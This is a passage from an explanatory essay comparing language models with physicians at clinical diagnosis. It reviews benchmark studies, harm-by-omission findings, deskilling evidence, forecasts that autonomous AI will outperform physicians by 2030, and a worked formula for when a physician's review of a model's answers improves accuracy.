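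An invented question could use the man from the first section, who has sharp chest pain and a swollen calf. You are considering a pulmonary embolism, then learn that his troponin is slightly raised. Does this make an embolism more likely, less likely or neither? A panel of experienced physicians answers first. The credit for each answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If 15 of 18 choose 0 (neither), two choose +1 (more likely) and one chooses −1 (less likely), the answers get 1, 0.13 and 0.07. A model that treats the troponin as proof of a heart attack and answers −2 (much less likely) gets no credit, because no panel member chose that answer.

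*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, by McCoy and colleagues, used 750 such questions from ten sets to compare models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who have finished their training. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the published version's results for ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8 percent, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9 percent, while a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1 percent. Models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

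The models chose the extreme ratings, −2 and +2, too often, and they often failed to recognise when a finding should change nothing. Models trained for reasoning were especially prone to extreme ratings, and PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its steps may make it less flexible. But o3, which is also a reasoning model, ranked first, so that can't be the whole explanation.

This is the best evidence that physicians still do better than models, but the score measures agreement with physicians. In the first section's example, a negative D-dimer lowered the chance of an embolism from 50 to 11 percent. Arithmetic can't settle whether that drop is a −1 or a −2, so the panel's most popular answer earns full credit. If the panel shares a mistaken habit, a model loses marks for avoiding it. A score of 100 percent is also an unrealistic target, since the average panel member would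 earn only 0.85 on a question with the 15-2-1 split above. Scores do rise with clinical experience, so the test picks up something that physicians learn. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the test as a "deliberately constrained proxy" that does not show how well a model handles uncertainty in its own written answers.

Normal findings should also affect a diagnosis, since physicians ask about them to rule out other conditions. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) reports that removing key normal findings from published cases lowered the models' top-1 accuracy by only 2 to 3 percent on average. This small drop could mean that the models made little use of these findings or that the rest of the case was usually enough for a diagnosis.

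### Choosing what to ask and what to test

MAI-DxO did well at ordering tests step by step on published cases, but other models have done worse on harder or messier material. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds: the first outpatient visit, the first week on the ward and long-term treatment planning. In each round, the model could request one item of information at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

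The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1 percent overall, and the models averaged 56.3 percent. They obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the third, often missing the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that obtained more information also scored higher (correlation of 0.69). This correlation does not prove that asking for more would have raised the scores, because a stronger model may both ask better questions and know more about blood cancer.

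Early mistakes also tended to last. A model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right in 323 attempts, and in 212 of those it was still not fully right by the third round. In another 156 attempts, the first diagnosis was correct but the final one was not, typically because the model still named the right cancer without its genetic subtype or risk group, which the third round required.

Braitsch and colleagues compare these failures with those of novice clinicians, but they base the comparison on earlier research on human error and report no physicians' scores on the 20 cases. A good haematologist wouldn't request everything available either, so without physicians' results we can't say how far below good practice 26 percent is.

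Physicians did take part in a study of emergency chest pain. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a simulation from 9,302 real visits to a Boston hospital and tested ten models on 400 of them. The rules resemble those of Microsoft's benchmark. A model starts with the triage record and the patient's history, orders priced tests and decides when to stop. It then gets a grade from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 again counts as correct. But if the model orders a test that the patient never had, the simulation returns a notice that no result is available instead of an invented result, and still charges for the test.

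The best model was correct in only about half of the cases. To find out why models failed, Wu and colleagues also ran each one with only the opening information and with the complete record. The share of the record's value that a model captured by choosing its own tests is

(own tests − opening only) / (complete record − opening only).

When models chose their own tests, most achieved between two-fifths and four-fifths of the improvement they showed with the complete record. For example, a model that scored 2.4 with the opening information, 3.0 with its own tests and 3.6 with the complete record would have achieved half. Poor choice of tests explains only some of the failures, because in 45 percent of failed cases the same model also failed when given the complete record.

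In many of the failures, the model based its diagnosis on one test value. Models that missed a heart attack typically had about one of the three available troponin results, so they could not detect the rise. Others treated a normal troponin as ruling out a heart problem, or never ordered the CT scan that would have shown an embolism or a torn aorta. Relying on one value in this way would have put the man with the blood clot at risk.

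Four emergency physicians in China worked through the same kind of case, and the researchers kept 307 of their answers. The physicians averaged 2.70 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the best model, Qwen3.8-27B. Six of the nine models in this comparison scored higher than the physicians. The physicians also spent $613 a case, compared with $105 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The physicians missed 33.6 percent of the time-critical diagnoses, while the models missed between 22.4 and 49.6 percent. Qwen3.8-27B missed 24.8 percent. Out of 125 cases, this would correspond to 42 missed by the physicians and 31 by Qwen3.8-27B, a difference that chance could explain if we treat the two groups as separate.

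The physicians were at a disadvantage because they read machine-translated American records in an unfamiliar program and each worked on different cases. The worst of the four missed 50 percent of the emergencies and the best missed 25.6 percent, so a different four could easily have produced a different result. It is fair to conclude that models have a serious weakness in choosing and weighing tests, but this study gives no reason to think physicians would have done better under the same conditions.

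### Harm from what the model leaves out

A model can diagnose a patient correctly and still give dangerous advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; not the chest-pain team) tested models' advice for harm on 100 cases based on questions that generalists at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, physicians rated dozens of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as harm by omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as harm by commission. An error counts as severe only if all three raters gave the action the most extreme rating.

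The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. In the current version of the study, their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, with the clinical tools doing best. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. For comparison, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases.

*IatroBench* (2026), a separate test of six models, also found that every model did more harm by omission than by commission. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission harm and 0.09 for commission harm. A developer that trains a model mainly to avoid saying anything dangerous would not detect this problem, because the harm comes from what the answer leaves out.

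It would be easy to conclude that physicians are safer, but the NOHARM team also tested 101 generalist physicians, who scored below the leading models on the same 100 cases. The comparison used an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the advice was appropriate) and recall (how much of the necessary advice was there):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

with more serious errors counting for more. So this is a diagnostic weakness with a gap in the models' favour, at least against generalists answering questions they would normally send to a specialist.

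The scoring probably exaggerates the omissions. The grading software often marked an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician may not think to write down even when asked for a complete plan. Physicians usually write shorter plans than chatbots do, so they may have lost more marks this way than the models. The comparison also used F1, which doesn't measure how often the physicians' plans could have caused severe harm.

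NOHARM also tested whether irrelevant details affect a model's advice. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not alter the recommendations, such as an extra item of past medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, which fits the script concordance finding that models often react to information they should ignore. The physicians worked only on the original cases, so nobody knows how much the same details would have distracted them.

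### The right diagnosis by an unsafe route

A patient can go without a necessary drug for most of a hospital stay, then receive the correct diagnosis on the day of discharge. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by replaying hospital admissions day by day. At each point, the model received only the results available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and whether the patient should stay. People with clinical training rated a sample of these decisions for potential harm, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements.

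In 96 heart patients' admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 55.2 percent of the model runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76.2 percent for American hospital records and 39.6 percent for a set of teaching cases. The most common fault in the Chinese hospital's cases was omitting something urgent.

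The figure is so high partly because each hospital admission offers several chances to fail, with an average of 4.8 decision points. If a quarter of decisions were unsafe and the errors were independent, there would be a 68 percent chance of at least one unsafe decision in four. Few physicians would have a perfect record by this standard either. The study doesn't show how they would do, since clinicians rated the models' decisions but did not work through the cases themselves. The hospital records show what the treating physicians did each day, so a blinded panel could rate those decisions in the same way.

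The ratings are also uncertain. In a pilot, ten raters judged whether 50 decisions carried moderate or severe potential harm, and their agreement was only 0.16, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A hospital could reasonably use this method to find dangerous patterns in a model's decisions, but I would not treat 55.2 percent as a precise estimate.

### French and English

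Most tests of diagnosis are in English, and a model may do worse when a patient or physician writes in another language. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) gave five models 180 written cases in French and English. Two physicians scored each answer out of 18 for its reasoning and final diagnosis.

Four models did worse in French, by 0.37 to 0.91 points on an 18-point scale, or 2 to 5 percent. They lost most of those points on reasoning, and only Llama-3.1-405B was significantly worse at the final diagnosis. OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference, but its median score was 18 in both languages, so the cases may have been too easy to reveal one. Testing in French also favours the models, because they have far more text to learn from in French than in most other languages.

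The physicians graded answers but wrote none, so this is another weakness on which models and physicians weren't compared. A fair comparison would depend on which physician is available, because one working through an interpreter might have language problems that a French physician with a French patient would not.

### What text cannot carry

A model reading a chart still depends on a clinician having examined the patient first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their chest-pain study that some of the cases can't be solved from the record because the decisive bedside finding is missing. Physicians do better here because diagnosis includes tasks a chatbot can't do from a typed description, such as pressing on an abdomen or noticing that a patient looks much sicker than an hour ago.

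Photographs remove part of that advantage. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* found that ChatGPT put the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 15 childhood rash cases, Gemini in 80 percent and Grok in 86.7 percent. Fifteen cases with one answer each are too few to rank the models. The paper also cites a larger comparison with 263 paediatric residents and specialists on 61 illustrated multiple-choice cases, in which ChatGPT and Gemini scored above the estimated range for the median specialist. Their accuracy varied widely from one disease to another, and choosing from a list of possible answers with a clear photograph is much easier than diagnosing a restless child in a dim room.

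Good scores on image tests can also overstate how well models read images. The NOHARM paper cites work in which models scored well on such tests without receiving the images, presumably because the accompanying text contained enough clues. In the chest-pain study, nearly every model scored the same whether it received only the written report of the electrocardiogram or the picture as well.

### Which weaknesses newer models have reduced

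Newer models are better at building a differential diagnosis and at correcting a wrong first diagnosis. In Rao and colleagues' study, models optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, against 0.67 for the others. Taking square roots converts these scores to roughly 87 and 82 percent accuracy. Differential diagnosis was still the weakest area. In the blood-cancer cases, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong first diagnoses and Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while the weaker Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. The numbers are small, but they make it hard to argue that language models are inherently unable to revise a diagnosis. The language gap may also have shrunk, if o3's result holds on harder cases.

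Much stronger models still make omissions and unsafe intermediate decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6 percent of the Chinese hospital admissions, but 35.2 percent of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a November test of online consultations, found that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored above 90 out of 100 on most measures of consultation quality, but no higher than 50 on one measure of clinical decisions. Patients could easily miss a bad decision when the rest of the consultation is good.

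For other weaknesses, the evidence still comes from older or smaller models. McCoy and colleagues' comparison with physicians includes no models newer than 2025, although *Medmarks* (2026) has since added the 750 questions to a larger set of medical tests. The French comparison includes none newer than o3. The chest-pain study is recent, but it used only models small enough to run on the researchers' own computers, probably for legal reasons. Chen and colleagues explain that the terms for using these American hospital records prevent researchers from sending them to public model services. The models that patients and physicians are most likely to use are therefore among the hardest to test on these records.

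## Whether and how fast the remaining gap will close

A claim that AI will soon match physicians can mean that models will diagnose written cases as well as physicians do, match them with live patients, achieve equally good health outcomes, or be legally allowed to practise. Models already match physicians on written cases. The other three do not automatically follow, and each could happen at a different time.

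The best models had overtaken generalist physicians on written cases by 2025, although experienced physicians may still be better at judging how much a new finding matters. Nobody has shown that models match physicians at diagnosing live patients. In the Boston clinic study, raters found AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the clinicians', but many of the clinicians had read AMIE's summary first. There is even less evidence on whether models improve patients' health. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes one encouraging result from a 2023 randomised trial in type 2 diabetes. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But adjusting one drug for a known disease is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

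States could let AI systems practise medicine before any of this evidence exists. In September 2026 the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, published a model bill that would let a state license a company to diagnose and treat patients with AI alone. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that a company would first get a provisional licence for two years, then a full one once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. A system could therefore treat patients before anyone outside the company had compared it with physicians. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. It is also possible that a system will outperform physicians for years while the law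 still requires a physician's signature.

### The argument for 2030

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue for an early date in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an opinion article that *JAMA* published in August. Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who once advised the White House on health policy. Their argument has these steps:

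1. Generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from the patient, making a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. AI is improving rapidly.
3. Physicians' skills are likely to erode as they come to rely on AI.
4. The gap will therefore probably widen in AI's favour.
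5. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who corrects its work tends to make the result worse. (The next section tests this step.)
6. Superior autonomous AI will therefore probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

Two of the four authors stand to gain if this is right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. Even if he's right, the authors' financial interest is a reason to check which studies they left out. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they dismiss the 83-study review from the first section because 80 of its studies used older versions of ChatGPT, and set aside another study because it left out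 the strongest models. Both choices make sense in a forecast about future models, but they also favour the authors' conclusion.

The paper includes substantial caveats. Most of its evidence comes from simulations. A few recent studies found physicians equal to or better than AI, for instance at diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes, and in cases with atypical features. Models can behave unpredictably when testers deliberately try to make them fail, and robots can't yet perform surgery or deliver a baby on their own.

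The first premise holds for written cases and simulated consultations, but the size of the models' lead is uncertain. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the 2025 study with patient actors, AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90 percent of consultations and the physicians in 37 percent, according to epocrates. The multi-visit study, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues' *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), used different physicians and scenarios. Specialists in that study approved of the treatment in 87 percent of AMIE's first visits and 66 percent of the physicians'. AMIE's score hardly changed between the studies, so the lead fell from 53 points to 21 almost entirely because the physicians scored higher.

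Part of that remaining lead comes from how fully each side wrote its plan. Specialists found AMIE's treatment recommendations precise enough after 96 percent of first visits, compared with 62 percent for the physicians. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* quotes Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics, who attributes many of AMIE's advantages to precision and completeness rather than clear differences in clinical correctness. Patients benefit from an exact dose and a follow-up date, but physicians could supply those if they had a better form to fill in.

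### How fast models have improved

The *New England Journal* case conferences provide the longest record of progress, because researchers have tested several generations of models on them. In 2023, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman found that GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 39 percent of 70 cases. According to Medical Economics, o3 did so in 60 percent of 377 cases. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 scored 58 percent on 61 cases with reasoning turned on. The table adds the plain models' scores on SDBench, which uses cases from the same journal but requires the model to request the findings.

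| Model | Released | Correct diagnosis first, given the written case | Correct final diagnosis on SDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 39% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | no comparable figure | 49% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 60% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 58% | 79% |

Accuracy on the written cases rose by about 21 points in the two years between GPT-4 and o3, or roughly 10 points a year. We can't tell from these figures whether the apparent stop after o3 is a real slowdown. GPT-5 came only four months later, when the earlier rate would predict a gain of three or four points, and with 61 cases the sampling error on its score is about 12 points either way. The language models that grade these tests add more noise. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, the automatic grader agreed with physicians 86 percent of the time.

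Most of the improvement seems to have come from adding reasoning. At its minimum reasoning setting, GPT-5 ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 43.9 percent of cases, about five points more than GPT-4 had two years earlier on different cases. Raising the setting to "low" added 14 points, and higher settings added little more. The open model Qwen3 also gained about 14 points, from 21.3 to 35.2 percent, when Lopez and colleagues switched to its reasoning version. Because most of the gain seems to have come from a single change, it is a poor basis for projecting steady improvement to 2030. The next gain could be larger or smaller, and nobody knows when it will come.

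Memorised cases probably don't explain the rise in accuracy. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* compared cases that appeared before and after the models' training data ended and found similar accuracy on both.

A different test shows steady gains in models released since then. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) ran successive versions of Google's smaller Gemini models through 3,200 scenarios, five times each, and checked whether the answers followed clinical guidelines. Gemini 3 Flash followed them in 74.8 percent of answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 83.1 percent, so the share of answers that departed from the guidelines fell by a third in about a year. Major departures fell from 0.79 to 0.49 percent, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the worst errors, which matter most if nobody is checking, may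 not have become rarer. At 0.49 percent, a service would make about 4,900 major errors per million answers.

### A newer model against a specialised design

Progress in diagnosis seems to depend more on general models than on specialised medical systems. The version of AMIE in the multi-visit study ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was already old. Google had trained the model further on medical conversations and built AMIE as two programs, one that talks to the patient and one that reads clinical guidelines and drafts a plan.

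Liévin and colleagues compared 12 combinations of model and design on the same 100 scenarios to find out what each part contributed. A language model played the patient, and an automatic grader scored the results. The full AMIE system produced an appropriate management plan in 72 percent of visits. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 95 percent with a basic prompt and none of the medical additions, and in 94 percent with AMIE's two-part design. The design raised scores for weighing alternatives from 60 to 73 percent in the plain older model, but only from 90 to 93 percent in the newer one.

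Gemini 2.5 Flash also played the patient and did the grading, so it was grading its own answers. It was also much harsher on AMIE than people had been, since specialists had approved of AMIE's overall plans in 95 to 98 percent of visits. The 23-point difference between the old system and the new model is therefore doubtful. The finding that the design adds little to the newer model is more reliable, because both sides of that comparison use Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a separate test of 600 drug questions, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored about as well as AMIE, though they were given the relevant drug labels and AMIE had to search for them.

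Specialised training can still help a newer model. *ResidencyRL* (2026) reports that practice in simulated consultations raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score for management reasoning on AMIE's multi-visit test from 80.1 to 88.4 percent. The Decoder points out that software like MIRA's, which connects a model to a hospital's records, is still needed however good the model is. But most of the diagnostic ability now comes with the general model, so patients and physicians get each improvement as soon as a company releases it.

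### Are physicians losing their skills?

The third premise relies heavily on a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the live video. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

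A fall of that size would matter to patients, because missed adenomas can turn into cancers. But the study had no control group. The patients may have changed between the two periods, or the endoscopists may have sent their easier cases to the rooms with the software.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before they had the software, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced ones improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software. Their rate was 36.3 percent after it was removed, which was not a significant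 change from the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

Across both groups, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.95 times the odds before, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.11. This interval is consistent with a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish study's 0.69. However, the two studies counted different things, and the experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have depended on it.

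Neither study involved a language model. Spotting a growth on video takes a moment of visual attention, while working through a differential diagnosis takes minutes and gives the physician time to disagree with the model. A physician who reads a model's reasoning might also learn from it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI apart from the Polish study, so the third premise is a reasonable worry, but little evidence supports it so far.

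If models keep improving and physicians stay as they are, the gap widens even without deskilling. The Polish loss of six points would be small beside o3's lead of about 44 points over internal medicine physicians on the *New England Journal* cases, a figure the *JAMA* article cites, according to Medical Economics. Deskilling matters more for safety, because a physician who has lost the skill can't catch a model's mistakes or take over from it. Emanuel accepts part of this in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), where he says hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work when a power failure or cyberattack takes the computers down.

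### Messy cases and the doorman

The *JAMA* article responds in part to Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he predicts that physicians with AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". He agrees that AI will often outperform physicians when someone gives it curated facts, but objects that patients don't arrive with them. A physician has to turn a rambling account, an old chart and a worried spouse's remarks into a short statement of the problem, and most of the diagnosis depends on getting that statement right.

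He cited an Oxford study in which models did much worse when laypeople described the case than when the models received the written vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026; published on 2 September) that the laypeople were describing somebody else's illness. One layperson read that a patient had the worst headache of their life and told the model about a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that a person who actually had that headache would have told the model it was the worst of their life.

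This criticism of the study is fair, but it doesn't settle the matter. Real patients also leave things out because they are frightened or embarrassed, or because they see no connection. The man with the blood clot in the first section mentioned his flight only because the physician asked. A model needs to ask such questions too, and Emanuel and Baker-Butler have better evidence on whether models do this. Specialists in the 2025 AMIE study judged its questions about past illnesses favourably in 85 percent of consultations, against 50 percent for physicians, and its questions about medication in 68 percent, against 45. Those patients were actors answering from a script. The reply also cites a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned the patient online and then recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of the physicians, who had access to them. That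 result is much harder to attribute to curated facts, although it doesn't show that the patients recovered faster.

Wachter now expects AI to learn to build an accurate picture of a messy case. His remaining disagreement is about everything else physicians do, and he compares them to a hotel doorman. A hotel that thinks a doorman only opens the door will replace him with an automatic door, and may discover afterwards what else he did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, while physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. They compare keeping physicians in charge to letting people drive when driverless cars are safer.

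The driving comparison is weaker than it looks because people have counted the crashes of driverless cars and human drivers on real roads, but no such count exists for AI diagnosis. The 12 million figure also has to be compared with the number of errors a model would make with the same patients. Emanuel himself told Southwick that nobody has a good estimate of how often physicians misdiagnose, and that researchers need those data to make the comparison.

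Prasad has a more effective reply to the doorman analogy. He accepts that patients need human comfort but doubts that they need it from the person who chooses the treatment. He estimates that an oncologist may spend 5 percent of the week on long talks about the end of life, many of which a palliative care doctor or nurse could have instead. If he is right, patients could keep much of what Wachter values even if physicians no longer made the diagnosis.

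Other physicians argue that doctors have a role that more accurate AI would not remove. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an article by Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that a person must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a decision and answer for what happens. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, similarly questions whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Probably no one would, but partly because someone has to take blood and give drugs. These arguments concern who should be allowed to practise medicine,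 so a higher diagnostic score would not settle them.

### Better decisions and better health

Even a model that makes better decisions with real patients might not make them healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji bases this point on decades of attempts to improve hospitals, which often raised easily measured results, such as whether staff followed a recommended step, without patients doing better. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where advice from a language model improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure.

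The Kenyan trial tested a model advising clinicians, who may have ignored good advice, so it can't refute a claim about AI working alone. It does show that a gain on paper can fail to help patients, who may recover without treatment, fail to get the drug or not take it. Eric Topol, a cardiologist quoted by Southwick, similarly objected that none of the studies in the *JAMA* article took place in real-world medicine, so the article's claim "remains unproven". Emanuel answers that few such studies exist because nobody has settled the regulation, liability and payment they would require.

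Size is another obstacle. Suppose that treatment fails in a share p of patients whoever treats them, and that researchers want to rule out a failure rate more than d higher with AI. For the usual 95 percent confidence interval and an 80 percent chance of success, each arm needs about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

patients. If p is 10 percent and d is one percentage point, that is about 14,100 patients in each arm. Detecting a 10-point difference in diagnostic accuracy when about half the answers are right takes only about 390. A large online clinic could run the bigger trial, but its developers would probably replace the model before the results were in. Evidence about health will therefore trail evidence about diagnosis by years, even if the models themselves are ready.

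### What a better model can't supply

Some diagnostic errors come from missing facts, and a better model helps with these only if it can get the facts. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* tested GPT-4o and the stronger o3 on 377 cases revealed in stages. After the first stage, o3 had almost no advantage, listing the correct diagnosis in 27 percent of cases compared with 24 percent for GPT-4o. By the fifth stage, o3 had made much better use of the fuller description, gaining 28 points while GPT-4o gained 15.

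Language models still have room to improve at diagnosing patients by questioning them. In the simulated conversations of *CLIMB* (2026), GPT-5.6 identified the patient's disease in 85.7 percent of cases when given the full record, but in only 70.2 percent when it had to ask the questions itself. It reached 81.0 percent when given findings that a decision tree had collected. A separate program identified the disease in 91.7 percent of cases from the answers to GPT-5.6's questions, so those answers contained most of the necessary facts and GPT-5.6 failed to use them, which a better model could fix. When patients also had a second disease, GPT-5.6 found the original one in only 61.3 percent of cases by asking its own questions.

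Wrong facts in a medical record are harder to deal with than missing ones. Some are obvious to any careful reader. A commenter on Prasad's post describes a real record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. But if a physician entered a mistaken diagnosis ten years ago and every later note copied it, the chart may contain nothing that contradicts it, and someone has to repeat the test or question the patient again to find the error.

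Disputed reference diagnoses can also hide progress. Suppose that the recorded diagnosis is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. A perfect model would disagree with the record in those 10 and score 90. A group of physicians who diagnosed 88 of the other cases correctly, but made the same mistakes as the record in those 10, would score 98. The physicians would score eight points higher than the model even though the model was right in 12 more cases. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be errors in the reference diagnoses.

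Rare diseases show how much the choice of reference diagnosis can matter. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* also tested CaBot, a diagnostic system running on GPT-5.4, on the referral letters of 72 patients whose own physicians could not diagnose them. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 64 percent of cases, but for 46 of the 72, the reference was only a specialist centre's leading hypothesis. In 26 cases where the letter did not mention the diagnosis, CaBot named it in eight, or 31 percent, about half the overall rate. That is still remarkable for cases this difficult.

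### Earlier forecasts, and how to check this one

Predictions about AI and physicians have a poor record. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have passed. According to epocrates, the *JAMA* article makes an exception for radiology in its argument because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

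Vinod Khosla predicted in 2024 that AI would soon make medical care essentially free and let doctors extend their care five- to tenfold, according to *Will AI Replace Doctors?* (Battelle, 2025). Two years later, care is nowhere near free, but "soon" is too vague for the forecast to be proved wrong. It is too early to check Bill Gates's 2025 prediction that AI would replace many doctors within ten years. Sceptics have also had to revise their views. Wachter writes that until recently many physicians, himself included, assumed that making sense of a messy case would remain a human skill.

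The forecast gives a date, 2030, but "some, maybe many" workflows could describe almost any outcome. A single approved service for renewing prescriptions would satisfy "some", and no one has said how many workflows would count as "many". The headline of a STAT article by Emanuel and Baker-Butler (2026), *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*, makes a bolder claim, because AI would have to outperform physicians who use AI, not just be ready for use.

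A more useful forecast would name a complaint and a result, for example that by 2030 a randomised trial will show that patients with a suspected urinary infection do no worse when an AI diagnoses and treats them without a physician. Such a result by 2030 seems likely for a few common complaints that a patient can describe by text or video, if regulators allow the trials. It seems much less likely for a first visit by an 80-year-old with four diseases and a long list of drugs, because most studies so far have left out such patients.

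## Whether a physician who checks the model improves the result

Emanuel and his co-authors argue that once a model is consistently better than physicians, a physician who corrects its answers tends to make them worse. She can catch some of the model's mistakes, but she can also overrule its correct answers, and the more often the model is right, the more correct answers there are for her to overrule.

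Let m be the probability that the model's answer is right. Let c be the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and s the probability that she spoils a right one. Right answers that survive the review make up m(1 − s) of all cases, and corrected answers add (1 − m)c, so

accuracy after review = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)c.

Review helps only if the corrections, (1 − m)c, outnumber the spoiled answers, ms. Dividing both by s(1 − m) gives the condition

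c / s > m / (1 − m).

If the model is right 70 percent of the time, a physician who reviews its answers improves accuracy only if she is more than 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, she must be more than 9 times as likely, and at 99 percent, more than 99 times.

Suppose a model diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, and a physician who reviews its answers corrects 50 of its 100 errors. If she also replaces 10 percent of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones, she adds 90 errors, and accuracy falls from 90 to 86 percent. If she replaces only 2 percent, she adds 18 errors, and accuracy rises to about 93 percent. A hospital that counted only the errors she corrected would count 50 in both cases, so it could not tell whether her review helped.

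A physician's review makes the final diagnoses more accurate if the model's own accuracy is below c / (c + s), and less accurate if it is above. Here c is the share of the model's wrong diagnoses that the physician corrects, and s is the share of its correct diagnoses that the physician changes to wrong ones. For a physician who corrects half of the wrong diagnoses, the break-even accuracy is 83 percent if s is 10 percent and 96 percent if s is 2 percent.

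A physician can improve the model's results without being more accurate than the model. The combined accuracy equals the model's if she accepts every answer and her own if she ignores the model. To do better than either alone, she has to overrule the model mostly when it is wrong.

### Physicians alone, with a model, and the model alone

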